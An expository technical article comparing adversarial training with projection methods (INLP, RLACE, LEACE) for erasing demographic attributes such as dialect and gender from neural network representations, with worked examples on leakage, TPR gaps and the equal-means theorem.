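# Adversarial Training and Projection Methods for Erasing Attributes from Representations: The Direct Comparisons

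## Adversarial removal and how its success is measured

A neural network turns each input into vectors, lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and computes its answer from the last of them. The vector at a given layer is the input's representation at that layer. It usually contains more information than is necessary to compute the answer. The representation in a network that classifies the mood of a message, for example, may also contain clues to the writer's age, gender or dialect. Concept erasure methods remove such a property from the representation while leaving the rest usable. Developers want concept erasure for fairness and privacy, and researchers also use it to test how a network behaves without the property.

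The methods fall into two main families. Adversarial removal trains the network on its main task alongside a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict the unwanted property from the network's vectors. The training penalises the network whenever the adversary predicts well. Projection methods leave a trained network's weights unchanged and remove certain directions from its vectors. Choosing between the two depends on how one measures how much of the property remains, and early work on adversarial removal measured this incorrectly.

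Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a model to predict whether a tweet's sentiment is positive or negative. Its encoder, a small recurrent network, turns each tweet into a vector of 300 numbers, and a classifier on top uses that vector to predict sentiment, the main task. The protected attribute is the tweet's dialect, African-American or Standard American English. Training used no dialect labels, and the data were balanced so that knowing the dialect gave no help in guessing the sentiment. Even so, a new classifier given only the trained encoder's vectors identified the dialect correctly for 64.5% of tweets, where guessing gives 50%. A network trained directly to predict dialect reached 83.9%.

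In many later studies, the top of the network is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Projection methods work specifically against linear classifiers.

### The objective and one training step

Write *h* for the encoder, *c* for the task classifier and *a* for the adversary. Each tweet *x* has a sentiment label *y* and a dialect label *z*. The loss *L* is a number that grows as a classifier puts less probability on the right label. Adversarial removal then looks for a solution to

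$$\min_{h,\,c}\;\max_{a}\;\Big[\,L\big(c(h(x)),\,y\big)\;-\;\lambda\,L\big(a(h(x)),\,z\big)\Big]$$

The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so maximising over *a* minimises that loss and gives the best dialect predictor that training can find. Minimising over *h* raises the adversary's loss and lowers the sentiment loss. The task classifier *c* appears only in the first term and learns to predict sentiment.

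Ordinary training software lowers one loss for all weights at once, so it cannot directly handle two opposed goals. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. They wanted a classifier trained on, say, synthetic images to work on real ones, so they sought features that did not reveal which collection an image came from. Although they were not working on fairness, the same method applies unchanged when the attribute to hide is a writer's dialect.

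1. The encoder computes the vector for a tweet. The reversal layer passes it on untouched, and the two classifiers predict sentiment and dialect from it.
2. Each classifier adjusts its own weights to lower its own loss. The adversary therefore gets slightly better at dialect.
3. Both losses also send a gradient back to the encoder, a list of how much each loss would rise if a given encoder weight rose. The sentiment gradient arrives as it is. The dialect gradient passes through the reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ.
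4. Each encoder weight θ changes by $-\mu\left(\partial L_{\text{task}}/\partial\theta-\lambda\,\partial L_{\text{adv}}/\partial\theta\right)$, where μ is the learning rate.

Suppose the sentiment gradient for one weight is 0.3, the dialect gradient is 0.5, and μ is 0.1. If λ is 0, the weight falls by 0.03, which improves sentiment prediction but makes dialect easier to detect. If λ is 0.5, the weight falls by only 0.005. If λ is 1, it rises by 0.02, which makes dialect harder to detect but slightly worsens sentiment prediction. So λ controls the tradeoff between predicting sentiment and hiding dialect.

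No default value of λ is safe for every setup. Elazar and Goldberg found that at λ = 5 their sentiment classifier's accuracy never rose above 50%. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, used a different encoder and deliberately skewed training data. Raising λ from 0.01 to about 1 made their classifier treat the two dialect groups more alike and improved its accuracy on balanced test data, but above roughly 16 the bias grew again.

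An adversary can receive the model's output instead of its hidden vector, as in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), where it also receives the true label for some definitions of fairness. The paper proves that the output becomes independent of the protected attribute if the adversary predicts that attribute as well as its input allows and still does no better than guessing from base rates. During training, it is easy to check whether the adversary does better than base rates, but hard to check whether a better adversary is possible. If one is, the proof does not apply.

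### Why the adversary's own score is not the test

During training, the adversary's accuracy typically falls to chance and stays there. This shows only that the adversary's current weights no longer work on the current vectors. Other weights might still recover the attribute, because the encoder has been updated at each step against one particular set.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) starts from a bound on a classifier's error in a new domain. The bound depends on how well the best classifier in a family can tell the domains apart. The training adversary is only one member of that family at one point in training, so it gives a loose estimate. That was tolerable because the researchers cared about accuracy in the new domain, which they could measure directly. Someone who wants to remove an attribute has no such second check unless they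 freeze the encoder and then train a new classifier, called a probe.

Elazar and Goldberg ran this check. After 50 passes through the data, their adversary scored 49.0% on dialect. They then froze the encoder and trained a probe, which they call the attacker, with the same architecture on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%. (Their table gives the difference as 5.0 points, not 7.0, apparently because it compares distances from 50%. A classifier that is wrong more often than chance is also informative.) On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe reached 59.7%. The pattern held for a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, and for two more attributes.

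| Main task / protected attribute | Task accuracy, before → after | Probe accuracy, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment / dialect | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
| Mention / dialect | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mention / gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mention / age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

Adversarial training removes more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing in the first row, and about a sixth in the gender row. The adversary scored near 50% in every case, so one could not tell from its score how much of the advantage had been removed.

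Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had overfit by hiding the attribute only in the training tweets. They trained probes on nine tenths of those tweets and had them predict the attribute for the remaining tenth. The probes scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the information was present even in the data the adversary had seen. Rare words may be part of the explanation. Tweets that at least nine of ten separately trained probes classified the same way contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly, and the adversary has few chances to act on a word that seldom appears.

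Widening the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 helped for gender but not for dialect on the sentiment task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8%, with sentiment accuracy at 63.8%. With ten, the main task failed to train. With the data skewed so that each sentiment class drew 80% of its tweets from one dialect, the probe scored 73.5% with no adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. No setting worked best in every case, and none eliminated the leakage.

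Newer networks show the same thing as the small ones of 2018. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retested six adversarial methods on motion-sensor recordings, using a scale from 0, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, to 100, the accuracy of a classifier that sees the original data. For gender, the six methods scored between 0.0 and 18.2 when measured by their own adversaries, but between 56.0 and 65.7 when measured by newly trained classifiers. One method went from 0.0 to 64.2. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which concerns vectors exported from language models that write summaries, training against a two-layer adversary lowered a simple probe's accuracy on gender only from 0.769 to 0.700. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar recovery, which it finds more likely when the adversary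 has limited capacity or the attribute correlates with the main task.

### Leakage

Leakage is a probe's accuracy in predicting the protected attribute, compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. That baseline is 50% when two classes are balanced, but if 85% of the people in a sample are men, a probe can score 85% by predicting "man" every time, without using any information from the representation.

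Han and colleagues use probes to measure leakage from the last hidden layer and, separately, from the output, meaning the scores the task classifier gives to each class. When the task classifier is linear, its outputs are weighted sums of the hidden values, so a linear probe on the hidden layer can do any calculation that a linear probe on the outputs can. Apart from training error, linear leakage from the hidden layer is therefore never lower than from the output. It can be far higher, because the task classifier may give no weight to the directions that carry the attribute. Hidden-layer leakage is the relevant measure for anyone who publishes the vectors, though someone who publishes only decisions can reasonably use output leakage.

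Probes also differ in strength. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, while a nonlinear probe, such as a network with a hidden layer, can detect combinations that no single sum captures. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines protection relative to a class of classifiers, and calls an attribute guarded if no classifier in that class predicts it better than a majority guess. A "linearly guarded" attribute is protected only against linear classifiers, so a nonlinear probe may still recover it. The failure of a single probe is thus weak evidence that an attribute has been removed. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face-recognition vectors, takes the better approach of training four families of attacker and reporting the worst case.

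### The TPR gap

Leakage describes the vectors. It does not say whether the classifier's decisions treat groups differently, and for that most studies use the true positive rate, or TPR: of the people who really belong to a class, the share that the classifier recognises. For group *g* and class *y*,

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}=P(\hat Y=y\mid G=g,\;Y=y),\qquad \mathrm{Gap}_{g,y}=\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y}-\mathrm{TPR}_{g',y}$$

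where $\hat Y$ is the prediction and *g′* the other group. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, introduced the measure for classifiers that guess a person's occupation from a short biography. One of theirs recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points for women. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier found, so a recruiter who relied on it would have started from a more lopsided pool than the real one.

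With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, and Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, combine them into a root mean square over the set of classes *C*:

$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}}_{g}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y\in C}\mathrm{Gap}_{g,y}^{2}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a classifier is tested on three occupations, each with 100 women and 100 men. It recognises 50 of the women and 70 of the men among surgeons, 90 and 80 among nurses, and 75 and 75 among teachers. The gaps for women are −0.20, +0.10 and 0. Their plain average is only −0.03 because the gaps for surgeons and nurses partly cancel. The root mean square is √((0.04 + 0.01 + 0)/3), or about 0.13. Three equal gaps of 0.10 would give 0.10, although the average size of the gaps is the same in both cases. Romanov and colleagues say they used this formula to give more weight to large biases, which they cared more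 about.

A low leakage figure does not guarantee a small TPR gap. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that zero leakage does guarantee it on balanced data, but the last step of the proof fails. Suppose that, on such data, a classifier labels as positive 90% of the truly positive tweets and 10% of the negative ones in one dialect, and 70% and 30% in the other. Half the tweets in each dialect come out positive, so dialect cannot be predicted from the output, but the TPR gap is 20 points. A network can also have high leakage and a small gap, since it may encode the attribute in its vectors without using it. A comparison of methods therefore needs both measures.

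### The two recurring datasets

Most of the direct comparisons use one or both of two datasets. The first consists of tweets from a corpus introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and colleagues matched each tweet's location to census figures, then used place and wording together to estimate how closely the tweet follows African-American English. Later papers often call this label "race", but it is an estimate about language, and Blodgett and colleagues caution that not all African-Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African-American. Sentiment labels come from the emojis in the tweets, which researchers delete from the text before training.

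Later studies of these tweets mostly start from DeepMoji, a pretrained encoder from Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017), *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations*. It was trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis a message contained, and it represents each tweet as a vector of 2,304 numbers. Before any removal, these vectors contain a lot of information about dialect. A probe that Elazar and Goldberg trained on them identified the dialect 84.7% of the time.

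The second collection is Bias in Bios, a set of 397,340 short English biographies from the web. It covers 28 occupations, ranging in size from professor (118,400 people) to rapper (1,406). De-Arteaga and colleagues took each person's occupation from the opening sentence, inferred gender from the pronouns, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest of the text. Copies in later studies are slightly smaller because some of the web pages have since disappeared. The set remains in use, and the main result in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) comes from it.

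## How the three projection methods work

After adversarial training, a better adversary might still recover the attribute. Projection methods avoid most of this doubt because they aim only to stop linear classifiers from predicting the attribute, and these are simple enough that ordinary training reliably finds the best one. Three projection methods, INLP, RLACE and LEACE, recur in the comparisons with adversarial training. Each multiplies every vector by a matrix that removes its component along one or more directions, but they differ in how they choose the matrix.

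### Projection and the nullspace

For an attribute with two values, a linear classifier needs only one score, the weighted sum $w\cdot x = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$, where $w$ is its weight vector. It predicts one value if the score is above a threshold and the other if it is below. The nullspace of $w$ is the set of vectors whose score is zero. In two dimensions it is a line through the origin perpendicular to $w$, and in $d$ dimensions it is a subspace of $d-1$ dimensions.

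To project a vector onto the nullspace, one subtracts the part of it that lies along $w$:

$$Px = x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w,\qquad P=I-\frac{ww^{\top}}{w^{\top}w}$$

Every projected vector has score zero, so the classifier gives the same answer for every input. Projecting a second time changes nothing, which is the defining property of a projection. This projection is also orthogonal, meaning that each vector moves at a right angle to the nullspace and so lands on the nearest point in it. Ravfogel and colleagues prove in *Null It Out* that the distance between two vectors changes by at most the difference between their components along $w$, so two vectors with equal scores stay the same distance apart.

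A small artificial dataset can show how the three methods differ. Each vector has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Half the vectors belong to group A, with mean (1, 0), and half to group B, with mean (−1, 0). Within each group, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The protected attribute is the group.

$x_2$ alone carries no information about the group, because its distribution is the same in both groups. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 84% of the time. Adding $x_2$ can still help, because within a group an unusually high $x_1$ tends to come with a high $x_2$. Subtracting $0.8x_2$ from $x_1$ therefore cancels much of the noise in $x_1$ without changing the distance between the group means. The score $x_1-0.8x_2$ has means of +1 and −1 and a variance within each group of $1-2(0.8)(0.8)+0.8^2=0.36$, which is a standard deviation of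 0.6. Each mean is 1.67 standard deviations from the threshold at zero, so the classifier is right 95.2% of the time, which is the best any linear classifier can do on these data.

### INLP: remove what the classifier uses, then repeat

INLP, or iterative nullspace projection, applies the projection above again and again.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the current vectors.
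2. Project all the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and return to step 2. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing the majority class, or after a set number of rounds.

The output is a single matrix, the product of the projections from all the rounds. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension. With more values, the classifier has a weight vector for each value, so a round can remove several dimensions.

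The product of INLP's projections is itself a projection if each classifier starts from zero weights and trains by gradient steps on a convex loss (one whose graph curves upwards or is straight, like squared error or the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use). Such training only adds multiples of the training vectors to the weights. Those vectors all lie in the earlier nullspace, so the new weights lie there too, at right angles to the old ones. Products of projections are not always projections in general. In practice, multiplying many matrices accumulates rounding errors, so the INLP code keeps all the weight vectors and recomputes their joint nullspace each time.

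On the example data, the first round finds $w=(1,-0.8)$ and moves every vector onto the line $x_1=0.8x_2$. For example, the point (2, 1) moves to about (1.27, 1.59). A new probe can use only the position along that line, which is proportional to $0.8x_1+x_2$. This score has group means of ±0.8 and a variance of $0.64+1.28+1=2.92$, so each mean is 0.47 standard deviations from the threshold, and the new probe is right 68.0% of the time. A second round removes the remaining direction and turns every vector into (0, 0), which erases the attribute and all other information in the vectors.

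INLP's first round fails because the best classifier's weight vector tilts away from (1, 0), the direction between the group means, to cancel noise. Removing the tilted direction leaves part of the difference between the groups. The group means move closer together, from ±(1, 0) to about ±(0.39, 0.49).

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) describe a second problem in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. The INLP experiments mainly used support vector machines, a type of linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups. The points near the border determine the classifier's direction, and the many points further inside have little influence. Two datasets with the same outline can therefore yield the same projection even if most of their points are in different places, and that projection may hide the attribute well in one dataset and hardly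 at all in the other. They report that INLP took 10 to 15 projections to hide gender in word vectors from linear classifiers, while a better choice of direction took one.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from INLP's long runs that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in the space of word vectors. But in the example, INLP needs two rounds and removes every direction in the space, even though the attribute shifts the vectors in only one. The number of rounds depends partly on how the other features correlate, so it is a poor measure of how many directions an attribute occupies.

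For fair classification, Ravfogel and colleagues add two steps. After the projection, they retrain the network's last layer on the main task and keep the rest of the network frozen, because the old last layer may rely on directions that the projection removed. They also train each round's attribute classifier only on examples from one randomly chosen main-task class, such as nurses. This matters because an attribute that can't be predicted across the whole dataset can still be predictable among nurses, and measures like the TPR gap compare people within one occupation.

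### RLACE: a game against the best linear classifier

INLP chooses each projection to defeat the classifier it has just trained, without regard to the next one. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, choose the projection with the next classifier in view. For a chosen number $K$ of dimensions to remove, they look for

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P_K}\;\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(z_n,\;\theta^{\top}Px_n\big)$$

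Here $\mathcal P_K$ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove $K$ dimensions, $\theta$ is the weight vector of a linear classifier, $z_n$ is the attribute of example $n$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner minimum is the lowest loss that any linear classifier can reach after the projection. The outer maximum is attained by the projection that makes this loss highest.

This is adversarial removal with restrictions. If one takes the objective for adversarial training, drops the main-task loss, freezes the encoder and puts a trainable projection on top of it, the expression above is what remains. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves describe their game as a special case of adversarial training. (They use the word "adversary" for the projection, not for the classifier.)

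Because of these restrictions, there is no λ to tune, and the method needs no main-task labels. A trained encoder can learn to encode the attribute in a new form that the current adversary misses, whereas a projection can only delete directions. Because the classifier is linear and its loss is convex, training it to convergence gives the best linear classifier for those data, so only a nonlinear adversary could do better on them.

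The search for $P$ is still difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the search cannot move in a straight line from one candidate to another. In two dimensions, for example, averaging the projections onto the horizontal and vertical axes gives the matrix that halves every vector. This matrix removes no information, since a classifier can compensate by doubling its weights. RLACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, allows such averages during the search and returns to a true projection at the end. The enlarged set, called the Fantope, contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its own special directions) all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $D-K$, where $D$ is the number of entries in each vector. (The paper's displayed definition gives the sum as $K$, which fits the removed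 part, $I-P$.) For a true projection, every eigenvalue is exactly 0 or 1.

The algorithm then alternates:

1. Hold $P$ fixed and take a gradient step on $\theta$ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and take a gradient step on $P$ that raises the loss.
3. The new $P$ will usually lie outside the Fantope, so replace it with the nearest matrix inside. This means subtracting the same amount from all its eigenvalues and cutting them off at 0 and 1, with the amount chosen so that they add up correctly.
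4. At intervals, freeze $P$, train a classifier to convergence and record its loss.

At the end, RLACE takes the $P$ with the highest recorded loss and rounds it to a true projection by keeping the $D-K$ directions with the largest eigenvalues. Step 4 serves the same purpose as the probe that Elazar and Goldberg trained after adversarial training had finished, but RLACE includes this check in the method and uses it to choose $P$.

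There is no proof that this search succeeds. The game is convex–convex, meaning that the loss is convex in both the classifier's weights and the projection. With $\theta$ fixed, the score $\theta^{\top}Px$ is linear in $P$, and a convex loss of a linear score is convex. In an earlier version of the paper, Ravfogel and colleagues mistakenly called the game convex–concave, with the loss concave (curving downwards) in the projection. The order of moves makes no difference in a convex–concave game. In the corrected version, they thank David Schneider-Joseph for finding the mistake and specify that the projection comes first and the classifier responds to it. They also note that convex–convex games are NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case, and that their alternating steps are not guaranteed to converge. They kept the simple procedure because it worked well in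 their experiments.

The game has an exact solution when the loss is squared error and $K=1$. The best projection then removes $X^{\top}z$, the direction in which the vectors covary with the attribute, where $X$ is the matrix with one example per row and $z$ is the column of attribute labels. INLP with the same loss removes the direction of the regression weights, $(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}z$. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the two directions generally differ. On the example data, the covariance direction is (1, 0), while the regression weights point along (1, −0.8).

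The RLACE optimum for the example therefore removes the direction $(1, 0)$ and maps each vector $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,x_2)$. Because $x_2$ has the same distribution in both groups, a probe's accuracy is at chance, 50%. The mean squared edit, the average squared distance between a vector before and after projection, is the average of $x_1^2$. This is 2.0, the sum of 1 from the variance within the groups and 1 from the squared means.

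### The equal-means theorem

Cross-entropy gives the same optimum on these data, for a reason that applies far beyond this example. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when linear classifiers cannot recover an attribute from a representation. They say that a representation linearly guards an attribute if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives the same output for every input. They then prove that the following conditions are equivalent.

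- The representation linearly guards the attribute.
- Every group has the same mean vector.
- The cross-covariance between the representation and the attribute is zero.

The cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ contains the covariance of each number in the vector with an indicator for each value of the attribute. For a two-valued attribute, it reduces to a single column, $p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, where $p$ is the share of examples with $z=1$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the group means. It is therefore zero exactly when the means are equal. In the example, it is (0.5, 0).

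The proof that equal means are enough takes one line, Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. Take any linear predictor $\eta(x)=Wx+b$ and look at the examples whose attribute is $z$:

$$\mathbb E\big[L(\eta(X),z)\mid Z=z\big]\;\ge\;L\big(\mathbb E[\eta(X)\mid Z=z],\,z\big)\;=\;L(W\mu_z+b,\;z)$$

If every group has the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that always outputs $W\mu+b$. Averaged over the groups, the linear predictor therefore does no better than this constant predictor, and so no better than the best constant predictor.

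Conversely, suppose the means differ. The best constant predictor under cross-entropy has zero weights and assigns probability $p$ to $z=1$ for every input. At this predictor, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is $\mathbb E[(p-Z)X]=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$. The covariance is nonzero because the means differ, so a small step along it lowers the loss, and some linear predictor beats the constant.

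The theorem explains the results on the example data. One round of INLP leaves the group means apart, so a probe can still learn something. Removing (1, 0) makes them equal. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the LEACE work, neutralising the difference between the means is necessary and sufficient for an attribute with two values, so removing one dimension is always enough. Ravfogel and colleagues had been surprised to find that removing a single dimension of word vectors hid gender from linear classifiers. An attribute with $k$ values requires removing at most $k-1$ dimensions.

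The theorem also makes much of RLACE's search unnecessary. When the two groups are the same size, the exact solution for $K=1$ under cross-entropy is to remove the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$, which takes only two averages and a subtraction to compute. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already proposed this for any two groups, under the name Mean Projection, because equal means seemed a good way to make the groups hard to tell apart. They did not prove that it defeats every linear classifier in terms of loss, but this follows from the theorem.

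*Null It Out* defined guarding in terms of accuracy, which is a little different from guarding against loss. Suppose that 90% of group A sits at +1 and 10% at −9, while 90% of group B sits at −1 and 10% at +9. Both means are zero. A classifier trained with a convex loss ends up with a weight of zero, because a few distant points cancel out the rest. But a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the examples correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues saw this weakness in Mean Projection and offered a variant that uses a multidimensional median, which resists outliers but takes too long to compute for long vectors. They found that the mean worked well on their word vectors.

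In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related point about scores that rank examples. They also note that an eraser computes its means from a sample, so the guarantee holds only for that sample. If a probe fitted on that sample performs at chance, this confirms the algebra but is not evidence about new data. A useful test needs examples that were not used to fit the eraser.

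### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

By the theorem, an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, $x\mapsto Px+b$, guards the attribute if and only if $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$. The zero matrix satisfies this, and so do many others. *Representation Surgery* (2024), which adapts the same mathematics to shifting a model's vectors towards a chosen class, likewise starts from the fact that many affine maps guard an attribute and one must choose among them. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, selects the one that changes the vectors least:

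$$\min_{P,\,b}\;\mathbb E\,\lVert PX+b-X\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX+b,\,Z)=0$$

Belrose and colleagues solve this in closed form, that is, by a formula that needs no search:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb E[X]\big),\qquad W=\big(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\big)^{+}$$

$\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, with all groups pooled. The sign $^{+}$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when there is one. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions spanned by $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The formula does the following:

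1. It subtracts the overall mean and multiplies by $W$. This step is called whitening. Afterwards every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated (apart from directions in which the data never varied).
2. It takes the part of the whitened vector that lies along the directions that covary with the attribute.
3. It converts that part back to the original coordinates with $W^{+}$ and subtracts it from the original vector.

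In the example, the pooled covariance matrix has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it. The variance of $x_1$ is 2 rather than 1 because the distance between the groups adds to it. Whitening turns the same point (2, 1) into about (1.31, 0.58) and puts the group means at about ±(0.80, −0.30). The point's component along the line through those means is (0.97, −0.36). Undoing the whitening turns this component into (1.2, 0), and subtracting that from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, 1).

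The same calculation maps a general vector $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0.8x_2,\,x_2)$. Both group means are then at the origin, and a linear probe has 50% accuracy. The mean squared edit is the average of $(x_1-0.8x_2)^2$, which is $2-1.28+0.64=1.36$, about a third less than the RLACE optimum's 2.0.

The 0.8 is the coefficient in the best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$. The only weighted sums of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that do not covary with the group are multiples of $x_2$, and LEACE replaces each number in the vector with its best linear prediction from those sums. It therefore leaves $x_2$ unchanged and replaces $x_1$ with $0.8x_2$. RLACE sets $x_1$ to zero, which discards the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ could have restored. LEACE in effect solves a separate least-squares problem for each number, so the answer does not depend on how the numbers are weighted. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same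 map is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product.

For an attribute with two values and an invertible covariance matrix, the formula shortens to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mathbb E[X])}{w\cdot\delta}\;\delta,\qquad \delta=\mu_1-\mu_0,\quad w=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,\delta$$

The vector $w$ is, up to scale, the weight vector of the least-squares classifier. In the example it points along (1, −0.8), the direction that INLP removes first. INLP uses $w$ to determine both how much to subtract and in which direction. Mean Projection uses δ for both, while LEACE uses $w$ for the amount and δ for the direction.

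LEACE can thus be seen as one round of INLP with a least-squares classifier, run on whitened vectors. Whitening removes the correlations that tilted the classifier's $w$ away from δ, so the two point the same way and one round is enough. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, proves the closely related result that removing the concept's direction is equivalent to LEACE when the vectors already have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.

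LEACE needs attribute labels to compute the means and covariances, but not to edit new inputs. If the new inputs are also labeled, an even smaller edit is possible, which Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE. It subtracts from each vector the part that a regression on the attribute predicts. In the example, it subtracts 1 from $x_1$ in group A and adds 1 in group B, for a mean squared edit of 1.0. Ordinary LEACE's mean squared edit is 0.36 larger because it has to infer the group from the vector.

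### Orthogonal and oblique projection

The LEACE map in the example is a projection, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It is oblique rather than orthogonal because it moves vectors horizontally onto a slanted line, not at a right angle to the line.

INLP and RLACE both use orthogonal projections because these move each vector to the nearest point of a given target space. But guarding the attribute does not determine the target space. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) separates the choice of a projection's kernel, the set of vectors it sends to zero, from the choice of its range, the space on which vectors land. To guard the attribute, the kernel must contain the difference between the group means. The range can be chosen freely as long as it does not overlap with the kernel, and LEACE chooses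 it to keep the edit small.

| Method | Direction sent to zero | Where vectors land | Best linear probe | Mean squared edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | unchanged | 95.2% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | (1, −0.8) | line $x_1=0.8x_2$ | 68.0% | 0.83 |
| INLP, two rounds | all | origin | 50% | 3.00 |
| RLACE optimum | (1, 0) | line $x_1=0$ | 50% | 2.00 |
| LEACE | (1, 0) | line $x_1=0.8x_2$ | 50% | 1.36 |

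LEACE and the first round of INLP move the vectors onto the same line. INLP moves each vector by the shortest route, so the edit is only 0.83, but the two group means end up at different points. LEACE moves each vector parallel to the difference between the group means, so the means end up at the same point.

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were uncorrelated, $x_2$ would be no help in predicting $x_1$, and LEACE would give the same map as RLACE. The more the features correlate with one another, the more an oblique projection can save. (The example is unusually kind in another respect. After RLACE or LEACE, the two groups have identical distributions, so even a nonlinear probe would fail. Equal means alone do not ensure this.)

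Oblique projections can make vectors longer, which orthogonal projections never do. LEACE, for example, maps (0, 1) to (0.8, 1), which is 28% longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of language models, the vectors at some layers of some models grew until the computation broke down. They therefore check whether the erasure would raise the total variance. If it would, they blend the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection that also guards the attribute, in the proportion that keeps the total variance unchanged. Any such blend still maps the difference between the means to zero.

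Whether the smaller edit helps depends on how the vectors are used next. Holsteg and colleagues prove that if one trains a new linear classifier on the projected vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its predictions depend only on the kernel. In the example, RLACE leaves $(0,x_2)$ and LEACE leaves $(0.8x_2,x_2)$. Both contain only the number $x_2$, so a new classifier can use either equally well. The result does not cover several rounds of INLP, which send more directions to zero.

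The range matters with regularisation, or when the later layers of the network stay frozen. After RLACE, a frozen layer that relies on $x_1$ receives zero for every input. After LEACE, it receives $0.8x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.57 with the original $x_1$.

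## Tweet sentiment and dialect: INLP against adversaries

Han and colleagues compared INLP with adversarial training on the dialect tweets, using the same encoder and test data for both. A frozen copy of DeepMoji turns each tweet into 2,304 numbers, which pass through two trainable layers of 300 units each. A linear classifier then uses the output of the second layer, called the hidden layer, to predict whether the tweet is happy or sad.

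In the training data, happy tweets in African-American English and sad tweets in Standard American English each make up 40%, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Guessing a training tweet's sentiment from its dialect is therefore correct 80% of the time. In the test data, all four combinations are equally common, so the same guess is correct half the time.

The standard model trains on these data with no attempt at removal. For INLP, Han and colleagues project a trained model's fixed vectors and fit a new linear classifier to the result. In the adversarial versions, a three-layer network tries to predict dialect from the hidden layer, and a gradient reversal layer with λ = 0.8 sends its gradient back to the two trainable layers. One version has a single adversary and another has three. The last version, which is the paper's own proposal, also has three but adds a penalty to keep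 them from all learning the same thing:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{diff}}=\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\neq j}\big\lVert H_i^{\top}H_j\big\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $H_i$ is adversary $i$'s internal vector for one tweet, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries of the product. This sum is large when units in two adversaries respond to the same tweets and zero when the adversaries' internal vectors are orthogonal.

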